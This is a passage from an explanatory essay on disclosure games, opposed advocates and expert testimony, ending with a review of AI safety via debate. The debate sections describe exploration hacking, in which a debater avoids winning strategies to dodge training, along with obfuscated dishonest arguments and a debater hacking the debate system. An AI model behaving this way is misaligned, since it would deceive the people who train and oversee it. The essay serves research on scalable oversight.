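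The disclosure rates allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Suppose a receiver always guesses 2.25 after silence. With one sender, she earns on average 7.6 points a round less than the 110 points for a perfect guess. With two senders, the shortfall would be 6.2 points if the computer chose between them at random, and 4.2 if she always preferred a sender who revealed his number. On these assumptions, being able to choose a sender helps her at least as much as the additional disclosure does.

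About 70 per cent of the improvement from 7.6 to 6.2 comes from 3s and 4s. A receiver who guesses 2.25 after silence underrates these numbers, so a sender who reveals a 3 or 4 helps both himself and her. She overrates 1s the most, and senders with a 1 stayed silent more than 90 per cent of the time in both treatments.

Competition therefore made receivers more accurate but did not remove the bias in the senders' favour. Across hidden and revealed numbers, receivers' guesses were on average about a fifth of a point too high in both treatments. If they had paid what they guessed, like the buyer in the first example of a disclosure game, they would have overpaid about as much with two sellers as with one.

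### Four sellers with ten measurements each

A sender with a single number can't be selective about what he reveals. Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, describes an earlier version of Penczynski and colleagues' study in which senders had several numbers to choose from. In it, 160 students at the University of Mannheim traded goods worth between 200 and 1,000 points. Each seller knew the value of his good and had ten measurements of it, which varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 100. He could show the buyer any of them but couldn't alter them. The buyer knew that the seller had ten measurements.

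The buyer then made a bid, and the computer drew a price at random from within 200 points of the true value. If her bid was at least as high as the price, she bought the good at that price. Her best bid was her honest estimate of the value, because a higher bid would only add purchases at prices she thought too high. If *v* is the true value and *b* is a bid within 200 points of it, her expected payoff is

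50 − (*b* − *v*)²/800.

The seller received her bid instead of the price, so he wanted her to bid high.

In the competitive version, four buyers each chose among four sellers, each of whom had their own good and measurements. Because the price followed the value, a cheap good was as attractive as an expensive one, and a buyer did best to choose the good whose value she could estimate most accurately. A seller could trade with any number of buyers, from none to all four. Everyone received feedback after each round.

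| Averages | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Excess of shown measurements over true value | 75 | 46 |
| Buyer's discount from the measurements she saw | 67 | 14 |
| Excess of bid over true value | 6 | 25 |
| Buyer's payoff | 40.5 | 42.7 |

Sellers were more open when they competed, showing all ten measurements 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they didn't compete. Buyers rewarded this by choosing sellers who had shown 1.4 more measurements than their competitors. The measurements from these sellers were only about 39 points too high on average.

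But buyers cut their discount by more than the sellers' selectiveness fell, so they overbid by 25 points instead of 6. This happened even when they saw the same amount of evidence. Four measurements from a lone seller were 73 points too high on average, and buyers subtracted 60. Four measurements from a chosen seller in the competitive market were 74 points too high on average, but buyers subtracted only 16.

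Buyers earned about 2 points more with four sellers, which Zhang treats as negligible. Judging by the payoff formula, lost scepticism is only part of the reason they didn't earn more. Overbidding by 25 points lowers a buyer's payoff by less than 1 point, and even the 58-point error after four measurements lowers it by only about 4. Most of what buyers lost came from bids that were much too high in some rounds and much too low in others. A buyer who saw all ten measurements and bid their average would have earned almost 49 points.

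Experience may have made buyers more careful. The students changed roles halfway through, so those who bought in the last five rounds had already been sellers. With four sellers, they overbid by 15 points, while buyers in the first five rounds overbid by 36. But a regression covering all the games did not clearly confirm that the later buyers discounted more.

### Buyers who relax when sellers compete

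Zhang tested three explanations for why buyers lost their scepticism. They might have bid generously to thank a seller for being open, felt in control because they had chosen the seller themselves, or believed that competition had already made the evidence more representative.

To separate these explanations, the researchers had 93 new buyers play three games using evidence recorded from earlier sellers. In one, the buyers' bids no longer affected any seller's earnings. In another, they also had to accept a seller whom an earlier buyer had chosen. In the last, all four sellers' evidence came from people who had sold without competitors and had therefore been more selective.

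None of these changes restored buyers' scepticism. The average discounts were 0.9, 1.8 and 0.6 points, none distinguishable from zero. In the first five rounds of the original games, buyers had subtracted 57 points from a lone seller's evidence and 4 from a competing seller's. Zhang could not identify the cause, but noted that buyers in all three games still faced four sellers.

Penczynski and colleagues attribute buyers' loss of scepticism to how the situation is described, because buyers behaved differently when the experimenters merely called it competitive instead of monopolistic. They also report that this loss of scepticism is replicable and offsets the benefit buyers get from better disclosure.

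They compare this to the Peltzman effect, named after an economist who argued that drivers take more risks when their cars become safer. Buyers seem to regard competition as protection and stop protecting themselves. An experiment by Burdea, Montero and Sefton, which Zhang cites, had a similar result. Receivers became less sceptical when they had more control over which information to verify, even though they saw the same amount and selection of information.

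A firm could exploit this by appearing to face more competition than it does. For example, it might sell the same kind of product under four brand names that customers take for rivals, while disclosing as little as a monopolist. Zhang's buyers were in a similar position when they saw evidence from four former monopolists side by side. They overbid by 56 points, more than in either original game.

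Complicating a market doesn't always make buyers less sceptical. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, found that buyers adjust well when they are unsure how much evidence a seller holds, and if anything become more sceptical. Zhang's version of this test let sellers secretly buy five more measurements for 15 points, which they did about a third of the time. With one seller, buyers increased their discount from 67 to 73 points and overbid by less than 2. With four sellers, they increased it only from 14 to 19 and still overbid by 19, so knowing that a seller might have extra evidence to hide did not make up for the scepticism they lost when facing several sellers.

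### Why the studies disagree about welfare

Sheth attributes the different welfare findings to the difficulty of the task. Once her senders revealed a number, the receiver only had to repeat it. Zhang's buyers still had to work out how a seller had chosen the measurements he showed, so they could make mistakes even when sellers disclosed more.

Differences in feedback can't easily explain why Zhang's and Sheth's results disagree. Zhang's buyers saw the true value after each round, while Sheth's receivers got no feedback, so we would expect Zhang's buyers to have learned more about sellers' tactics.

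The wording of the instructions might matter, given what Penczynski and colleagues found. Zhang called the participants buyers and sellers, while Sheth called them S Players and R Players. If people become less sceptical because they think they are in a competitive market, they have less reason to do so when the labels are neutral. Sheth's receivers were as sceptical with two senders as with one.

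The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Zhang's buyers earned about 5 per cent more with four sellers than with one. By the rough calculation for Sheth's game, her receivers gained about 3 per cent, including the benefit of choosing a sender. Both studies are consistent with a small gain from competition, which Sheth treats as an improvement and Zhang treats as almost no gain.

Field studies of competition and disclosure don't agree either. Sheth contrasts her results with those of Jin (2005), who found that American health insurers in more competitive areas became less likely over time to disclose their quality through a national accreditation body. Sheth suggests that insurers, unlike her senders, could also compete on price or local reputation. Zhang cites a study by Burks and colleagues in which banks that faced more competition disclosed more, especially negative information.

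### What a direct test would require

Neither Sheth nor Zhang tested Milgrom and Roberts's theorem. Their senders competed for a receiver's business, but each could prove facts only about himself. Zhang says that the sellers in the experiment did not have strongly opposed interests, and defends this as closer to ordinary competition because companies seldom reveal information about each other's products.

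The senders in Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment had opposite aims and knew the same number, but they couldn't prove what it was. Block and colleagues' legal experiments compared two parties with an investigating judge, not with a single advocate. None of these experiments lets opposed senders prove the same fact at no cost and then removes one of the senders.

Sheth's game could be changed slightly to add a second sender who sees the same number as the first and can prove it, but earns more when the receiver guesses low. Suppose he mirrored Sheth's lone senders, revealing 97 per cent of 1s, 91 per cent of 2s, 71 per cent of 3s, 25 per cent of 4s and 7 per cent of 5s. If the two senders acted independently, both would stay silent about only 5 per cent of numbers, compared with 42 per cent for a lone sender. The hidden numbers would average 3, so even a receiver who inferred nothing from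 silence would be right on average.

This is a prediction, and real senders might behave differently if they knew an opponent could expose them. But part of it rests on behavior already observed in experiments. Sheth's senders revealed almost all the numbers they clearly stood to gain by revealing, and her receivers responded correctly to proof. When senders revealed a 2, for example, the average guess was between 2.01 and 2.04.

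Receivers may respond less accurately when the evidence is richer. When Zhang's lone sellers showed all ten measurements, and so hid nothing, the average of the ten was only about 10 points too high, yet buyers bid 40 points below that average. There were only 34 such cases, and risk-averse buyers had some reason to bid low. Still, the theorem's fourth premise, that receivers act correctly on what is proved, is less well supported in Zhang's experiment than in Sheth's game.

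A direct test should also vary how often the opponent has proof, because the Peltzman effect could outweigh the evidence he supplies if he lacks proof too often. Suppose a lone sender hides all his 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, and a fairly sceptical receiver guesses 2 after silence, which is half a point too high on average. If she hears that there is an opponent, she relaxes and guesses 3 whenever both are silent, which is 1.5 points too high on average. The opponent then reduces her average overestimate only if he can prove the number more than two thirds of the time.

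## How lay judges weigh conflicting claims

The theorem about opposed advocates assumes that the receiver acts correctly on whatever they prove. People usually do when the proof is a number on a screen, but a juror may have to choose between two engineers who disagree about what caused the same crack in a bridge. If neither engineer is hiding anything, an opponent has no withheld evidence to reveal, and the verdict depends on how well the juror weighs their testimony.

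A second advocate may still help a judge who misweighs arguments, by pulling her in the opposite direction from the first. To find out whether he does, we have to compare her decisions after hearing both sides with her decisions after hearing one. Comparing her with a perfect judge would not show whether he helps, because she will fall short in either case.

### Hearing one side of a dispute

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, asked students to predict how other students had voted on legal disputes. In one case, a drugstore manager had a union official arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor, and the official sued. All participants read the same neutral summary of the facts. Some then heard the plaintiff's arguments, some the defendant's, and some both. Those who heard one side knew that the voters had heard both.

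In the largest experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver closing arguments of nearly four minutes each. Students who heard both sides predicted on average that 9.9 of 20 voters would favour the plaintiff. Those who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6, and those who heard only the defendant's predicted 7.7.

These students made a different mistake from the naive buyer, who doesn't know what the seller left out. The written arguments in the first experiment added no facts to the summary, so participants could have worked out the missing side's case. They still leaned towards the side they had read, though less than the students who watched the videos. They leaned furthest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments.

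The students who heard one side were also more confident. Each participant gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true vote. In the video experiment, the average range was 7.9 votes wide for those who heard one side and 8.6 for those who heard both.

Hearing both sides removed the slant but did much less for accuracy. In the video experiment, students' predictions missed the true share of votes by an average of 22 percentage points after they heard both sides and 24 after they heard one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Albertazzi and colleagues found a similar pattern when lies were costly. Adding a second sender made mistakes less one-sided but hardly less frequent. Because the students were predicting other students' votes, we can't infer from their accuracy whether either group would have reached the right verdict.

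Brenner and colleagues found a remedy that doesn't require an opposing advocate. They asked half of another group of students to rate whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the gap between students who had read the plaintiff's case and those who had read the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so their main mistake had been giving it too little thought. But this remedy works only for people who know there is another side and can roughly guess its arguments. For example, a hotel guest who has never thought about parking charges can't rate the case against the hotel.

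An opponent can also push a listener the wrong way. In four experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), a case that weakly supported one side when people judged it alone often made listeners more confident that the other side was right. Suppose a juror thinks a defendant is probably guilty, and the defence calls a single witness who vaguely remembers seeing him elsewhere. She may infer that the defence has nothing better, which is sensible only if the defence had the money to look for other witnesses.

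### Simple rules for conflicting claims

Suppose a flood did $40,000 of damage to a warehouse. The owner guesses $90,000, while the insurer estimates $30,000 after a careful survey. The insurer has the stronger case, although his figure is a little low. The judge knows only that the damage was between $0 and $100,000.

| What the judge does | Award | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both and awards the middle of the possible range | $50,000 | $10,000 |
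| Splits the difference | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Follows the more confident speaker, who is the owner | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Follows the more confident speaker, who is the insurer | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Gives the survey four times the weight of the guess | $42,000 | $2,000 |

A judge who heard only one party and believed him would be wrong by $50,000 or $10,000, depending on which party it was, or $30,000 on average. Splitting the difference reduces this to $20,000. In general, if *c* and *r* are the two claims and *h* is the true harm,

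|(*c* + *r*)/2 − *h*| ≤ (|*c* − *h*| + |*r* − *h*|)/2.

The midpoint is therefore never further from the truth than the two claims are on average, and it is closer whenever the truth lies between them. Opposing advocates can thus help even a lay judge who can't tell a survey from a guess, because such a judge does better to split the difference than to believe one party picked at random.

The inequality treats the claims as fixed, but splitting the difference changes what the parties claim. The owner gains 50 cents for every extra dollar he asks for. If he overstates the damage by *x* and the insurer understates it by *y*, the award is wrong by (*x* − *y*)/2, so it favours whoever exaggerates more. An insurer who accurately reported the damage as $40,000 would raise the award from $60,000 to $65,000, so he does better by understating it.

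If the parties can exaggerate without penalty, both make the most extreme claim they can, and the judge does no better than if she had ignored them. But she still does better than if she had heard only the owner and believed him. If all amounts of damage are equally likely, her average error is $25,000 when she hears both parties and $50,000 when she hears only the owner.

A judge with a rough estimate of her own can instead reward moderation by adopting whichever claim is closer to her estimate, as in final-offer arbitration. If she thinks the damage was about $50,000, she awards the insurer's $30,000, because the owner's $90,000 is twice as far from her estimate. The owner would have done better to claim $60,000, which the judge would have accepted.

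A judge who follows the more confident speaker is in effect hearing only one side. In the warehouse case, this beats splitting the difference only if the more confident speaker has the stronger case more than three times in four. In experiments by Brenner and colleagues, students who heard one side were more confident but not more accurate, which suggests that an advocate who has thought only about his own case may sound surer than he should.

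Ignoring both parties works well here only because the damage happens to be near the middle of the range. If the damage had been $80,000 and the parties had claimed $90,000 and $70,000, splitting the difference would have given the right award, while a judge who ignored them would have awarded $30,000 too little.

In Block and Parker's legal experiments, people who decided cases under the adversarial procedure tended to divide the money equally, which suggests that splitting the difference is common. That compromise isn't possible when the decision is between two answers. Albertazzi and colleagues' decision makers, who faced such a choice, did no better than chance when the senders' reports conflicted.

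### Two experts who know the answer

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave 324 participants mathematics problems from an American college entrance test. Solvers had 60 seconds per problem to choose between two answers. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave the problem blank. The experimenters chose two participants as experts, showed them the correct answer, and let each recommend an answer to the others.

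One expert gained 50 cents for every solver who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's pay was the reverse. The solvers knew that the experts had opposite incentives, but they didn't know which expert gained from correct answers.

Solvers who heard both experts were 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than solvers who had no experts, although the 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. The gain came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where the chance of a correct answer rose by 37 points. In theory, the solvers should have ignored both experts, but they seem to have assumed that two experts who agree must be right. This assumption helped them because both experts lied about the same problem only twice, although nothing in the hostile expert's pay justified it.

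Boudreau and McCubbins did not include solvers with only one expert, so we can't tell what the second expert added. Suppose the friendly expert always tells the truth and the hostile one lies seven times in ten. A solver who follows the advice of one expert, without knowing which, is right 65 per cent of the time. If she hears both, they agree on 30 per cent of problems, and she is always right on those. If she tosses a coin on the rest, she is again right 65 per cent of the time overall.

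The second expert helps by showing her which problems are still in doubt. If she can solve six problems in ten by herself, she can rely on the experts when they agree and on her own work when they don't, which makes her right 72 per cent of the time. A solver who could only guess would gain nothing from the second expert.

Boudreau and McCubbins then fined both experts for lying. With fines of $1, $5 and $15, the solvers' chance of a correct answer was 51, 50 and 56 percentage points higher than without experts. Only the $15 fine was certain to deter a rational expert, because the hostile expert gained $1 for each solver he turned from a right answer to a wrong one, and with the usual 11 solvers a lie could earn him at most $11. The $1 fine made a lie unprofitable only if it would change no more than one answer. Even so, that fine made experts far more truthful, perhaps because they expected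 to fool few people or disliked lying when they were fined for it.

In other sessions the experimenters checked the experts' statements and replaced any false ones. When they checked every problem, the solvers' chance of a correct answer was 54 points higher than without experts. When they checked at random half the time, it was only 23 points higher, because an expert lost nothing by trying to lie. Adding a $1 fine for lies they caught raised the gain to 46 points.

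### Reasons that listeners can check

In another version, the experts could argue. Each had three chances to give reasons for his answer and reply to the other, and the solvers then read a transcript. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so the solvers never saw the experts agree. The solvers' chance of a correct answer was still 44 points higher than without experts.

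Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, examined which solvers benefited and on which problems. They divided solvers at the median math score on the entrance test, and counted a problem as hard if fewer than half of the solvers without experts got it right. The figures below are regression estimates of average earnings per problem, in cents, which is why one of them exceeds the 50 cents that a solver could earn.

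| | Less skilled solvers | More skilled solvers | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts, no reasons | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Two experts who give reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |

Without reasons or fines, hearing from two opposed experts did not help the less skilled solvers, who most needed advice. The more skilled solvers could sometimes work out for themselves which expert was lying.

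Reasons helped a great deal on easy problems and not at all on hard ones. If solvers left no blanks, 45 cents corresponds to 95 per cent correct answers and 12 cents to 62 per cent. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that on hard problems the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the experts simply accused each other of lying. A solver who can't check a line of algebra knows only that the two experts disagree, whereas checking it would give her something close to proof.

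Fines worked on hard problems too, because a solver doesn't need to understand an answer if she knows that neither expert has a reason to lie about it. But small differences between the arrangements deserve little weight. When the experimenters checked half the problems at random, solvers earned 43 cents on hard problems if the fine for a detected lie was $1, but only 14 cents if it was $2. It's hard to see why a larger fine would make solvers do worse.

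The participants in these experiments understood the fines unusually well, because the experimenters paid them to answer a quiz about the experts' incentives and explained any mistakes. People who merely hear that a witness spoke under oath may not think about what he would lose by lying. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) reports many experiments, including several national surveys, in which some people learned that a statement came from testimony in court or before Congress. This rarely changed their responses significantly. The threat of a perjury charge may make a witness more truthful, but it may not persuade listeners who would otherwise ignore him.

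### Experts who make each other less believable

In *Daubert* (1993), a case about scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court described opposing experts as a safeguard against unreliable science. *Dueling Experts* models how this could work. Each side's expert produces good evidence if it supports his side, and otherwise fabricates some. The experts therefore always contradict each other, and one of them always gives the judge the good evidence. But she sometimes mistakes good evidence for fabricated evidence, and vice versa.

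Suppose that each side is equally likely to be right and that the judge assesses any report correctly 80 per cent of the time. If only the plaintiff has an expert, the judge finds for the plaintiff when the report seems sound, and disregards it and tosses a coin when it seems bogus. She is then right 65 per cent of the time. If the defendant also has an expert, the judge follows the report that seems sound, and tosses a coin if both seem sound or both seem bogus. She is then right 80 per cent of the time.

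In general, if she assesses a report correctly with probability *s*, her chance of a correct decision is

1/2 + (*s* − 1/2)/2

with one expert and *s* with two. The second expert doubles her advantage over a coin toss, but if *s* is one half there is no advantage to double. A more sceptical judge would need only one expert. She would realise that a plaintiff with good evidence would not have presented a bogus report, and she would find against him whenever his report seemed bogus. This would make her right with probability *s* as well. The opposing expert can therefore replace her scepticism, but he can't replace her ability to tell good science from bad.

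An opposing expert might also raise *s* by explaining what is wrong with the other side's research, but the evidence for this is discouraging. In one mock trial, jurors read a transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. In some versions, a prosecution expert opposed him, either criticising his methods or not mentioning them. The opposing expert made guilty verdicts more common, even when the defence expert's research was sound and even when the opposing expert didn't discuss it. Jurors became more doubtful of all the expert testimony but no better at telling good research from bad.

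Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, examined whether jurors' existing attitudes and the way experts presented their credentials made this safeguard less effective. Her three studies used a sexual harassment trial, research on how easily children can be misled, and a murder trial. She also tried several changes designed to correct for both problems. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the experts. Levett thought the changes might help but needed more testing.

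General doubt is useful only if most expert testimony is bad. Suppose 30 of every 100 experts rely on flawed research, and jurors who hear no opposing expert believe 90 per cent of experts, whatever the quality of their work. The jurors wrongly believe 27 experts and wrongly reject 7, making 34 mistakes. If opposing experts reduce belief to 50 per cent for sound and flawed work alike, jurors wrongly believe only 15 but wrongly reject 35, making 50 mistakes. If 70 of every 100 experts relied on flawed research, the same loss of trust would reduce mistakes from 66 to 50.

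Another mock trial, with 155 participants, had a more encouraging result. In a sexual assault case, a forensic expert drew invalid conclusions from hair samples. When a defence expert explained the limits of those conclusions, more jurors voted not guilty. The judge's instructions had no effect on verdicts. But because the hair evidence was invalid, jurors who had come to distrust all experts would have voted the same way. To distinguish discernment from distrust, researchers would also have to test whether jurors still believe sound testimony.

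Opposing experts also depend on lawyers to call them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* asks whether lawyers know enough about good research to cross-examine an expert who relied on a flawed study, or to realise they should call their own expert.

### False balance

Hearing one speaker from each side can make a settled question look open. Critics often accuse journalists of creating this false balance. Suppose 100 engineers have inspected a dam, and 95 think it is safe. A television programme invites one engineer from each side. A viewer who knows nothing else and treats the two guests as representative will conclude that only half of the engineers think the dam is safe, when 95% do.

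If she had heard only an engineer from the majority and assumed that the others agreed with him, her estimate would have been 5 points too high. If she had heard only a dissenter, it would have been 95 points too low. Whether the second guest helps her therefore depends on whom she would have heard otherwise. If the programme had picked a single engineer at random, viewers' estimates would have been off by 9.5 points on average, far less than the 45 points with two guests, but if it had tossed a coin to decide which side to invite, the average error would have been 50 points.

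The argument for splitting the difference compares hearing two speakers with hearing one chosen by coin toss. But if a listener would probably have heard the better-supported side, giving the other side equal time can make her less accurate.

The majority's guest can correct the viewer's impression if he has proof of how his colleagues are divided. A viewer who responds correctly to proof will then estimate the majority's share at 95 per cent, however many guests the programme invites. But she may remember the dissenter's description of a cracked spillway better than a survey.

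When each side in a trial over a dam's safety hires an engineer who agrees with it, a juror sees one engineer on each side whether the profession is divided 95 to 5 or 50 to 50. The court can reduce this distortion by appointing a third engineer, chosen at random from those who inspected the dam. Suppose 95 percent of engineers think the dam is safe. A juror who treats the three engineers as representative will usually conclude that two thirds of the profession thinks so. Her average error falls from 45 percentage points to about 30, even though she is no better at judging their testimony.

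## What carries over to debate between AI systems

In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, two opposed experts who gave reasons helped solvers on easy problems, where solvers could check the reasons, but not on hard ones. AI systems raise the same difficulty when they produce proofs or programs that are too long for anyone to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about such work until they have narrowed their disagreement to one small step that a person can check.

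Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers, but raters who can't tell right answers from wrong ones reward whatever sounds right. In a debate, two systems argue against each other, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner.

### The protocol

Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater that said the most useful true thing." One debater's win is the other's loss. After training, people can use the answers without holding a debate.

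Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the debater defending Alaska points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Its opponent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither has a reply that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about the two places. A debater that drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii has conceded.

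Lawyers have to argue for their clients, but these AI debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a debater giving the right answer beats one giving the wrong answer with probability *p*. If both give the same answer, each wins half the time. Whatever its opponent does, each debater is then more likely to win with the right answer if *p* is above one half, and with the wrong answer if *p* is below one half.

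Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which in this simple case means that *p* is above one half. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

With a single debater, the judge can settle only questions whose right answer comes with a proof short enough for her to check. To show what an opponent adds, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program *H* that has limited time. If one debater offers a statement *x* in support of its answer to a question *q*, the program accepts it when *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. If an opponent can reply with a statement *y*, the answer survives only if there is some *x* for which

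*H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*.

Each further exchange adds another layer of this kind. When longer questions are allowed longer debates, two perfect debaters can lead the program to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

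For example, suppose a debater says there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. It also has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to its total. If it gives the correct figure of 41,538 for the lower half, it has to claim 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. Its opponent knows the right figures and challenges the upper half. The debater then has to divide that half in the same way, and after twenty divisions the dispute is about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime and finds that the debater has miscounted, after doing twenty additions and one test instead of nearly a million tests.

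The judge accepts the figure for the lower half without checking it because the opponent chose to attack the figure for the other half, so the method relies on what a debater leaves unchallenged. As in Lipman and Seppi's setting, a naive judge would draw this inference only if she followed a rule that required it.

Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

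### The four premises

The theorem about opposed advocates rests on four premises, and each has a counterpart in debate.

| Premise of the theorem | Counterpart in debate | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The advocates' interests are opposed | One debater's win is the other's loss | Yes, if the debaters pursue only the score |
| Every advocate knows the state | Both debaters are copies of one model | Roughly, for the answer itself |
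| Proof is free and nobody can forge it | The debaters narrow the dispute to a step the judge can check | For some questions |
| The receiver acts correctly on proof | The judge decides the last step correctly | Unknown in general |

Debate's clearest advantage over markets is on the first premise. A hotel may gain nothing by exposing a rival's parking charges, but a debate's designer can write opposition into the scoring. Irving and colleagues mention that this opposition could break down if a debater hacked the system that runs the debates so that both sides always win.

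On the second premise, two copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so neither should be able to hide a fact that the other lacks. But both may lack the relevant knowledge. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an answer of "I don't know". Debate would be useless if that answer always won, so the debater must be able to defend it against an opponent that argues the question is answerable.

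Debaters can make most of their claims whether or not they are true, but they can't forge evidence that the judge sees for herself, such as a passage from a document or part of a photograph. Two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows her the coin. Chance causes another problem, because a dishonest debater describing twenty coin tosses could report heads every time. The judge couldn't fault any single report, but the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million.

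The fourth premise depends on the human judges. A judge may hold a false belief so firmly that no argument will change her mind. She may have to check an inference that uses technical terms she has never seen. Under the rules, a debater loses if its opponent refutes one of its points, but she may still side with it because another point persuaded her. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, testing and training them, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Experiments are needed to find out how accurate judges are in practice.

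### What training has to achieve

The theorem describes what advocates do in equilibrium. Human advocates may reach that equilibrium by thinking about their interests, but AI debaters reach it only if training leads them to it, and Irving and colleagues know of no theory showing that it must. They describe a cycle that could prevent it, in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

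The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. For this one, a developer would need evidence that debaters with realistic computing power can play close to the equilibrium. It would also need evidence that training has stopped improving the debaters because they already play nearly as well as possible, rather than because they are stuck.

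The main worry about this last point is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. This violates the theorem's assumption that an advocate who would gain by proving a fact will prove it. One could test for exploration hacking by training the opponent further while leaving the suspected debater unchanged. If the suspected debater's score hardly falls, it was probably already playing close to its best. UK AISI says it does not yet know how to get reliable guarantees of this kind.

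### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent could always tell which half of the range was wrong. But in 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people played both sides, dishonest debaters could often use obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can locate.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a number several hundred digits long is prime. It is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into ten parts, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but has to guess which one to challenge. If the dishonest debater divides each challenged part into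 ten again, the opponent has one chance in a million of choosing the part that contains the factor in each of the first six rounds.

The opponent has the answer and an incentive to prove it, so the theorem's first two premises hold. The third fails because exposing the false claim would take more computation than the opponent can do.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain the quick test and show that it is easier to trust. They had more trouble with physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The dishonest debater chose a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. By repeating this, it either ended up defending a true claim or collected enough false ones to support almost anything.

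Honest arguments on such questions can also be long, with many steps that all have to be right. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one side say that a mistake is unlikely and the other say that there must be one somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments small enough to search, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

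### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gave the first provable answer to this problem, using arguments small enough to search. The debater must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent goes through the steps and challenges one that is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Because the debater has to spell out the reasons for each claim, it can no longer hide an error inside a claim that is too hard to examine.

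If solving the problem takes *T* steps of computation, the honest debater can win with roughly *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. For example, a person could supervise a system that drafts long contracts while reading only a few sentences of each. The protocol also deals with the coin-toss problem by having both debaters contribute to every random draw, so neither can pick a convenient outcome.

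The guarantee covers only questions for which a complete, checkable argument exists and the debater can produce it. That leaves out much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write down an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. Even when such an argument exists, having to write it out removes the main attraction of debate, which was avoiding that work.

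### Estimating instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to examining only part of an argument. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. A human judges the last one.

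Suppose there are ten subclaims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. The estimator gives each of them a 90 per cent chance of being true. It also says that they can't all be true, so the main claim fails. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

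Obfuscation therefore no longer pays. The prover can profit only by knowing something about the subclaims that the estimator has missed.

The estimator can cast the same kind of doubt on a true argument, so an honest prover needs an argument that tolerates some doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong every time.

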